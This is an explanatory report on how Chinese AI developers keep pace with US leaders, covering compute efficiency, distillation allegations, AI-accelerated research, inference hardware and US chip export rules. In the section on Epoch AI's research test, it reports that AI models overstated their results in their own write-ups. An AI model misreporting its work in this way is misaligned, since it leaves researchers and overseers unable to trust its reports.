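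V3 also needs less memory for attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, a model stores two lists of numbers, keys and values, for every token it has read. With V3's dimensions, the standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's design stores a compressed version of 576 numbers and reconstructs the rest when needed. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run, but it also helps with reinforcement learning, where the model must generate many answers.

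DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles the H800's peak speed and halves the data it has to move. Rounding errors can build up, but in DeepSeek's trials the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with more precise arithmetic. Training took 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about eight weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, it cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

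DeepSeek published both its weights and its methods, so other companies could build on them. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used a similar mixture-of-experts design and the same compressed attention. Jin and colleagues find that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted towards compression, more efficient inference and other ways of saving compute. They also find that outside developers improve open-weight models after release. In every size class, the best adapted versions matched or beat the official ones on standard tests. The gains were largest among small models, so outside improvements probably help frontier developers less than makers of small models.

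The newest Chinese models are much larger than DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters, and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, has more than four times as many. If K3 used every parameter for every token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 10,000 H800s about 2.4 years, even at the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved with V3. A model this large is therefore practical only if most of its parameters are unused for each token. But the unused parameters still take up memory. At one byte per parameter, V3 fits on nine H800s, while K3 needs 35.

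DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that K3 matches or beats Claude on some tests with far less computing power. In it, the technology specialist Alvin W. Graylin says Chinese companies build comparable models for a tenth of the cost and charge a tenth of the price. Low prices are weak evidence of low training costs, since a company can accept a thin margin or a loss to win customers. The US government also disputes that K3 was made with modest hardware, alleging that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300, a chip covered by the export controls.

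### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers. The student trains by next-token prediction, as in pretraining. In the original method, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible tokens. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, but that is enough to teach a student a style of reasoning.

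Distillation lets a student model learn from a teacher's worked solutions to problems the student can't solve, whereas under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model in its 2025 paper on R1. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems on the AIME mathematics exam. When it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without reinforcement learning, it solved 73%.

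Collecting answers is also cheap. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $125,000 at $25 per million tokens. The teacher's developer has already paid to discover how to solve the problems, so the follower avoids much of that cost. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because such models benefit from compute beyond their own training runs. Distillation can therefore make a follower's wait shorter than the formula gives.

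The method still requires a good base model, and the student learns only from the outputs it can get from the teacher. Copying those outputs gives the student no direct way to overtake the teacher, although it can then improve through its own reinforcement learning.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but training on closed American models without permission is disputed. According to DW, Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of sending their models masses of queries to copy their advanced reasoning, and the White House warned in April 2026 that China was doing this on an "industrial scale". After Moonshot announced K3 in July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington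 could impose sanctions over the alleged theft, and Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models.

The Chinese government called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying". Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, credits much of K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources rather than distillation. But she also compares distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests, where good scores may not reflect real learning.

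The most direct evidence would be records of who sent which queries, which the American companies hold and outsiders can't inspect. Release dates allow a rough check of the accusation against Moonshot. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is long enough to collect Fable's answers and train a finished base model on them, but pretraining a model of K3's size normally takes months. Fable's outputs could therefore have improved K3 in the last stage of its training, but they can't account for its base model.

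The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weak hacking results as indirect evidence of distillation. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests about attacking computer systems, so answers collected from Claude would contain few good examples of such work. A model trained on those answers could do well in general knowledge and programming and still be unable to build an attack. The British and American testers had switched off these filters on the American models, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have copied.

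On balance, the cyber scores are weak evidence of distillation. Moonshot could have produced the same pattern without any distillation by focusing on programming and office work, and K3 was also weak in advanced mathematics, which safety filters had no reason to block. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, by contrast, can build complete attacks. If Claude's filters kept Z.ai from copying this ability, Z.ai must have trained it another way, and Moonshot may not have tried to do the same.

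EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had responded by tightening their limits on using outputs to train outside models, without banning such training altogether. Terms of use deter companies that fear a lawsuit in an American court. To stop others, the model's owner has to detect and block suspicious accounts. Neither measure works for open-weight models, because nobody can see what a developer does with a model it has downloaded. Once one follower has published a strong model, the rest can distill from it instead.

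### What secrecy is worth

The catch-up formula can be extended to include secrecy. If followers learn each new method s years after the leader does, their wait becomes

t = s + ln k / ln 6

Each month that the leader keeps its methods secret adds a month to a follower's lag. A developer that had a third of the leader's compute and learned its methods four months late would trail by about 11 months, which is longer than almost every measured lag. So if followers have that little compute, either methods reach them in less than four months or they are finding their own methods and using distillation.

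Secrecy also determines whether faster progress helps or hurts followers. Suppose research speeds up so that the sixfold saving takes six months instead of a year. If everyone learns the new methods at once, a developer with a tenth of the compute catches up in under 8 months instead of 15. If the leader keeps its methods secret for four months, followers are still four months behind, but that lag now amounts to twice as much progress.

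Leading companies clearly think their methods are worth hiding. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. In 2026 Anthropic gave the research group METR access to internal data, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

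### AI that speeds up the leaders' research

METR assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

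The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

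According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The passages Anthropic removed include METR's reasons for the 80% estimate, so readers cannot check it.

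A lead of this kind should lengthen followers' lags. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and the follower keeps to the old pace. A year later, the follower is eight months of ordinary progress beyond the leader's starting point. The leader passed that level after four months, so the lag has grown to eight months. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot published its weights, about 13 months after Anthropic's pace changed.

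Either Moonshot must therefore have sped up too, or the public index doesn't capture all of Anthropic's progress. Some of that progress is in models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Adding newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

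Researchers may be getting much more help than a doubling suggests. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better methods are only one source of progress alongside growing compute, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding methods in turn takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

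√(research work × experiment compute)

Under the simplifying assumption that research work and compute matter equally, doubling the pace with the same experiment compute takes 4 times as much research work, and tripling it takes 9 times as much. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calls the estimate very uncertain.

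### Two readings of OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's pretraining losses have also been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note that ordinary scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in compute. Pachocki writes that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

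gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. The company then solved its problems and applied two years of work at once in a model code-named Spud, which appeared around the time the curve bends. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud in similar terms. Later models could then have gained from larger training runs that OpenAI couldn't use before.

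If the improvements came from a backlog, it can be used up only once, and a follower that learned the same methods could make the same jump. If AI is producing the improvements, the company with the best internal models may keep finding new ones faster than others can copy them. Loss measurements from other companies' models over the same period would help distinguish between these explanations. Kaplan has published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time, but developers measure loss on different texts, so the levels aren't directly comparable.

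Rivals can learn from a published loss curve how far a company has come, but not how it got there. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's curve gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. He did so to support a safety proposal in which developers would agree on limits to loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Ivanov estimates that such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if results from open-weight models also hold for closed ones. If the leaders alone observed the limits, followers would have time to catch up.

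### A test of whether AI can invent new methods

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could make a research discovery on their own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked models that had never seen the paper describing the technique to invent a training method that worked as well. With thousands of dollars' worth of chip time for experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully match the human method and already knew about it.

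AI agents find it easier to improve a number they can measure directly. The AI company Prime Intellect gives agents a small language model with 124 million parameters and asks them to reach a set loss in as few training steps as possible. They start from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. The winning improvements adjust the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. Agents can test many such changes and keep the ones that work, whereas Epoch AI's task also required them to think of a promising new approach.

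Epoch AI's result is consistent with METR's. Anthropic's researchers can choose the ideas and use AI to write code, run experiments and analyze the results, which could double the company's pace even if no model invents a method on its own. Epoch AI also tested only one invention, with public models and a budget far below what a leading company spends. Still, its result is evidence against the idea that the leaders' models, as of mid-2026, could already pull ahead without human researchers.

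Even much better AI researchers would need chips for their experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists compute among the bottlenecks that could slow progress after agents gain the creativity and judgment they lack. In Cotra's simple model, a follower with equally good AI researchers but a tenth of the leader's experiment compute would discover new methods about a third as fast.

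## What kind of computing power reasoning models need

Reasoning models need chips that can generate long texts quickly, which often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. A model generates text when it writes trial answers in reinforcement learning and when it answers customers' questions. A chip that is far too slow for pretraining can therefore still be useful for the later stages of training and for serving users.

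### Time spent on trial answers

Each step of reinforcement learning generates trial answers and then adjusts the model's parameters. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier studies in which generation took about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of each step's time. In their own tests, which had shorter answers, it took 49 to 58%. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a programming model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%.

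Generation takes most of the time because the chips work far below their peak speed, even though it accounts for only a quarter of the arithmetic. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of peak speed in pretraining and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. These assumptions are rough, since their appendix gives a range of 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning.

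Chips lose some of this time waiting, because in the simplest set-up a step can't finish until the longest answer is complete. *History Rhymes* describes a step in which the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a small project that trained reasoning models in Cantonese, the larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time.

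### How companies divide their compute

No leading company publishes the share of its compute that goes to reinforcement learning, and the known cases vary widely. DeepSeek's reasoning training for R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the amount used to train V3. The Cantonese project used 1,697 chip-hours for its main stage of reinforcement learning and 327 for continued pretraining and two other stages combined. The project's total excludes the original pretraining, which normally uses the most compute.

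Company accounts divide compute spending more broadly, between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic spent 60% of its compute budget on research and 40% on serving customers in 2025. If Anthropic devoted the same share of its research compute spending to final training runs as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs took about 6% of its total compute spending, and experiments and other research took about 54%. At Z.ai, research compute made up 58% of total spending, including salaries, in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures reposted by Awesome Capital (2026).

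The share spent on customers has not clearly risen. At Anthropic it seems to have fallen, from 40% in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026. But the earlier figure is an estimate from a reported profit margin and the later one comes from the company's accounts, so they may not be comparable.

Much of what companies count as research is also technically inference, because it consists of running a model. This includes generating trial answers and artificial training data, and running the coding agents that researchers use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The chips' work can therefore shift towards generation even if customers' share of spending doesn't grow.

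### Why generation depends on memory bandwidth

For each token, a chip does two operations with every parameter it reads, and a 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes. If the chip handles b requests together, it uses each parameter b times per reading:

operations per byte = 2b / 2 = b

Each chip also has a threshold at which its memory and its processing units are equally busy:

threshold = peak operations per second / bytes read per second

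When a workload performs fewer operations per byte of data than a chip's threshold, memory speed limits performance, and faster arithmetic would not help. Above the threshold, the limit is how fast the processing units can calculate. Engineers call this the roofline model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts generation for a single request at one to two operations per byte, far below the threshold of any modern AI chip.

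When reading a prompt, by contrast, the chip can process all the tokens together because they are available at the start. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) compared prompt reading with generation on Nvidia's H200, which has a threshold of about 206. Lowering the chip's clock speed slowed the main calculations in prompt reading, but in generation those calculations were already limited by memory. Pretraining resembles prompt reading because the text already exists.

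### The H100 and the H20

Nvidia's H20, a version of the H100 made for China, has much slower arithmetic and slightly faster memory.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Memory (billion bytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Threshold (operations per byte) | 295 | 37 |

NVIDIA's H100 data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second, but the chip reaches that speed only when half the parameters are zeros it can skip. Its ordinary speed is half that. The H20's numbers come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*.

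A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 billion bytes. The H100 takes 17.9 milliseconds to read them all, and the H20 takes 15. The next table shows how many tokens per second each chip could produce across all its users if nothing else slowed it down.

| Simultaneous requests | H100 | H20 | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 67 | H20, by 19% |
| 32 | 1,787 | 2,133 | H20, by 19% |
| 64 | 3,573 | 2,467 | H100, by 45% |
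| 256 | 14,293 | 2,467 | H100, 5.8 times as fast |
| 512 | 16,483 | 2,467 | H100, 6.7 times as fast |

The H20 stays ahead of the H100 up to about 44 requests. In pretraining, which is far above both thresholds, the H20 would be 6.7 times slower if both chips reached the same fraction of their peak speed. Before the H20 went on sale, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, which is close to the 19% in the table.

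Long chains of reasoning favor the H20 further, because for each new token the model must reread the keys and values it has stored for earlier ones. Each request has its own keys and values, so the chip can't share them across a batch as it does the parameters. Suppose they take up 100,000 bytes per token and each request has reached 20,000 tokens, or 2 billion bytes in total. With the 30-billion-parameter model also in memory, the H100 has room for 10 such requests and the H20 for 18. Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their full memory and produce one token per request, so the H20 produces 750 tokens per second and the H100 419.

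### What the calculation leaves out

Chips rarely reach the speed that their bandwidth allows. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each serving one request. The H100 reached 19 to 31% of its theoretical speed, while Nvidia's much smaller L4 reached 35 to 81%. Delays outside the memory can therefore outweigh a 19% difference in bandwidth.

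A chip with less bandwidth can be faster. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared the H100 with the cheaper L40S on batches of 32. The H100 has more than twice the bandwidth, but the L40S matched or beat it on four of five parts of the calculation because the small batches left much of the larger chip idle. The test used 32-bit arithmetic, so this result may not hold for ordinary 16-bit serving.

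Mixture-of-experts models stay limited by memory at much larger batch sizes than dense models do, because each expert handles only some of the tokens. In DeepSeek V3, the average expert handles one token in 32. A system of H100s would therefore need about 9,400 simultaneous requests to use each expert's parameters 295 times per read from memory, the threshold at which memory stops being the limit. A system of H20s would reach its threshold at about 1,200 requests.

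Other designs suit the H20 less well. Developers can arrange the attention calculation so that a chip does more arithmetic with each stored key and value. *GQLA* (2026) points out that a design tuned to the H800 reaches the arithmetic limit of the H20-3e, a later H20 with faster memory, and leaves part of the chip's memory bandwidth unused.

Agents also read far more than they write. Requests to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash averaged about 98,000 input tokens over two hours on 1 December 2026, according to company figures reported in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026). The model has 552 billion parameters. It uses about 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, according to Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). Reading 98,000 tokens from scratch would take at least 1.6 seconds on one H100 and 10.6 seconds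 on one H20.

The median wait for a first token was only 277 milliseconds, so DeepSeek must have split the processing of each prompt across many chips or, more likely, reused keys and values stored from earlier requests. Huxiu puts the stored data at about 890 bytes per token, so a request of 98,000 tokens takes up 87 megabytes. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis says such reuse is extremely common in agent work. Speed then depends on having enough memory for the stored data, moving it quickly between machines and sending each conversation to a machine that already holds it.

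### Older chips and separate sites

The arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data centre chips has improved much faster than their memory. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. At those rates, a five-year-old chip has about one eleventh of a new chip's arithmetic speed but more than a third of its bandwidth. It has therefore lost much less of its usefulness for generation than for pretraining.

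In reinforcement learning, developers can also generate trial answers at a different site from the chips that adjust the parameters. The generating site receives an updated copy of the parameters from time to time and sends back finished answers, whereas pretraining requires very fast connections because all the chips have to combine their results at every step. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of generation with a 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. At two bytes per parameter, sending a copy of that model over a 10-gigabit connection would take less than a minute.

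This arrangement has drawbacks. Gholipour and colleagues explain that if generation and training overlap, some answers come from an outdated version of the model, and the training software has to limit or correct for this. The copies of the model at the two sites must also assign nearly the same probability to each token, and using different chips at each site could worsen the rounding differences that held back training in Khatri and colleagues' tests.

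Chinese chips follow the same pattern. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that Huawei chips were used to refine an existing DeepSeek model, but says that Chinese chipmakers have done well with inference and still struggle with training. DeepSeek now serves V4.1-Flash to customers on Huawei's chips, but Huxiu describes DeepSeek's plan to pretrain a frontier model on them as a gamble, mainly because ten thousand or more chips must communicate quickly and recover from failures.

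A rule that limits arithmetic speed therefore restricts pretraining much more than generation. Nvidia designed the H20 around such a rule, before the US government changed how it treated the chip. The rule still makes inference more expensive for a company with enough users to fill large batches, because larger batches stop increasing the H20's throughput once the chip reaches its arithmetic limit.

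Counting arithmetic alone can also understate growth in the world's capacity for inference. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

### Rationed service in China

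When a developer doesn't have enough chips for its users, it can raise prices, turn away new customers or limit how much each person uses. Chinese developers did all three in 2026.

In May, DeepSeek permanently cut the price of V4 by 75% for companies that build the model into their own software, which set off a price war. At the end of June, it announced that it would double the price from 9 am to noon and from 2 pm to 6 pm Beijing time. A million output tokens from V4 Pro would then cost 12 yuan ($1.77) in those hours instead of 6. *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the company cited the need for "better distribution of resources" and a more stable service. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compares this to pricing in electricity markets. Moving some requests to the night lets the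 same chips serve more customers.

Moonshot stopped selling new subscriptions on 19 July, three days after it announced Kimi K3. It promised existing subscribers "all available computing resources" (Liu and Zhang, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*). *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) connects the decision to China's difficulty obtaining AI chips. In ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), the analyst Lian Jye Su agrees that Moonshot had too few chips for the surge in demand, but thinks the main reason was more likely that it hadn't expected K3 to be so popular.

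Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that in mid-November, some users of DeepSeek's free app and website began reaching a daily quota after less than two hours. DeepSeek also cut the longest permitted input to about 40,000 characters and stopped supporting long conversations inactive for more than a week. These limits save compute because the model has to process an old conversation again unless DeepSeek has stored that conversation's keys and values.

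Notices to users attributed the limits to busy servers, and TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) also attributes them to capacity. An industry insider told Yicai Global that DeepSeek may have to choose between training, paying customers and free chat. But DeepSeek may also have been preparing to charge for its app, since a developer had found code for managing quotas and a reference to a "coding plan" on its website. Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) describes the limits as part of a wider shortage of compute, during which Chinese developers are looking for growth from applications and other software built around their models.

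American developers are short of compute too, so rationing alone doesn't show that export controls caused the shortage. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute for a fall in its profit margin in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. The $5 billion was about half of what it spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter.

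## How the US export rules on AI chips work

The United States allows some sales of AI chips to China, but sellers of fast enough chips need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's speed, its destination and the home country of the buyer's parent company. Since 19 November 2026, it can also depend on who will rent the chip's computing power over the internet.

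### What needs a licence

BIS gives each controlled product an Export Control Classification Number. The first digit indicates the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter A stands for hardware. AI chips above certain performance limits belong to class 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them belong to 4A090. Some products that contain such a chip belong to another class, for example because they encrypt data. These have ".z" after their number and also need a licence, so a seller can't avoid the control by building the chip into a different kind of machine.

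An export from the United States can require a licence, as can a "reexport" from one foreign country to another or an "in-country transfer", in which a product gets a new user or use within one foreign country. The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of them, including China, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau the same way.

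TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export rules to them. It covers a foreign-made product if certain American technology or software was used directly to make it, or if the factory's essential equipment was made with such technology. Every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software, so the rule can reach chips that a Chinese company designed and a Taiwanese company made. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells factories that a chip for a restricted customer very probably needs a licence if it has more than 50 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion) and high-bandwidth memory.

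BIS announces in advance how it will review each type of application. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses the licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason for an exception. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. In a case-by-case review, it starts with neither presumption. BIS can also require a licence by writing to a single company, without publishing a new rule.

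### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The H100 performs 989.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the rules use the highest value. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros do not count.

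The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 19.4. A data centre chip belongs to 3A090 if it meets the conditions in any row of this table.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
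| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips for other purposes, such as gaming, are covered only if their TPP is at least 4,800.

The density limit stops sellers from avoiding the controls by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,958, below the limit of 4,800. But each would have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and it would still fall under 3A090.a.

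Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 and still stay outside 3A090.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

Before October 2022, the United States mainly restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, which could try to buy through others. The October 2022 rule restricted sales to the whole country. BIS argued that advanced chips helped China develop weapons, surveillance systems and the AI models used to design them. The rule applied to chips that had processing power equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 billion bytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992, met both conditions.

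Because the first rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could comply by slowing down only the connections, as it did with the A800 and the H800. A year after that rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection limit from 3A090 and added a limit on performance density, which brought the H800 under the export controls.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries from which chips might be sent on to China, although BIS would presume approval for most buyers in those countries. It required a licence to sell to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country, wherever the chips were going. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up their own data centres abroad to train models. Foreign companies that bought the chips could still rent them to Chinese customers.

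In December 2024, BIS turned to what China needs to make its own AI chips. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls on chipmaking equipment and on foreign-made products. The rule also put high-bandwidth memory in class 3A090.c if it moves more than 2 billion bytes per second per square millimetre of its area. Until then, a Chinese chip designer could combine its own processor with memory from South Korea.

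The next gap was at the factories, which may not know what a chip is for or who is really ordering it. In January 2025, BIS told chipmakers and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips fell under 3A090.a. A company could overcome the presumption in three ways, which depended on whether BIS had approved or authorised the chip's designer or had approved the company that packaged it (BIS, 2026).

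Nvidia's H20 chip stayed within every published limit, but its fast memory made it useful for running reasoning models. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or other chips with the same memory bandwidth or connection speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

The US government changed course in July 2025 and promised Nvidia licences to sell its H20 chip to China again. In August it began issuing them, and President Trump said the United States would receive 15% of the revenue. By then China's government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter ending in October 2025.

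### Case-by-case review for the H200

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table shows which well-known chips are within these limits.

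| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (billion bytes per second) | Review for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below 3A090, but licence required since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,830 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

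The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed and 20% more memory bandwidth, so it also suits pretraining and serving many users at once. Unlike the limits in 3A090, the January rule also takes memory bandwidth into account.

An exporter must meet several conditions to qualify for case-by-case review. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.

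The exporter must also keep within a volume cap. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States. BIS counts American shipments from the product's launch to the date of the licence application. If Nvidia had shipped 1 million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China could not qualify, because it would have no American shipments to count.

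The cap works less well as a limit on China's share of computing power. It applies to each product separately and doesn't count the newer chips that American companies buy. As long as Chinese customers can buy only older products, their licensed purchases will be much less than half of American purchases. But the cap doesn't fall when American customers switch to newer chips, because their past purchases still count.

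Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must check the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory size and connection speed. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch. These tests would reveal a chip that was faster than its licence allowed, but not how the buyer uses it after delivery.

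BIS relies on information and promises from the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe how the buyer will protect them and screen its customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A cloud company that rents out the chips needs BIS's approval to share the weights of models trained on them with anyone not named in the application. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, though the rule does not require inspections inside Chinese data centres.

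The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remains for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centres outside China. An H200 from TSMC's factory in Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States before going to China. A Chinese company could also have a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

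Because the chips pass through the United States, they are also subject to a 25% tariff that Trump imposed on certain advanced chips in January 2026. The tariff gives the government a share of the sales, as Trump had wanted.

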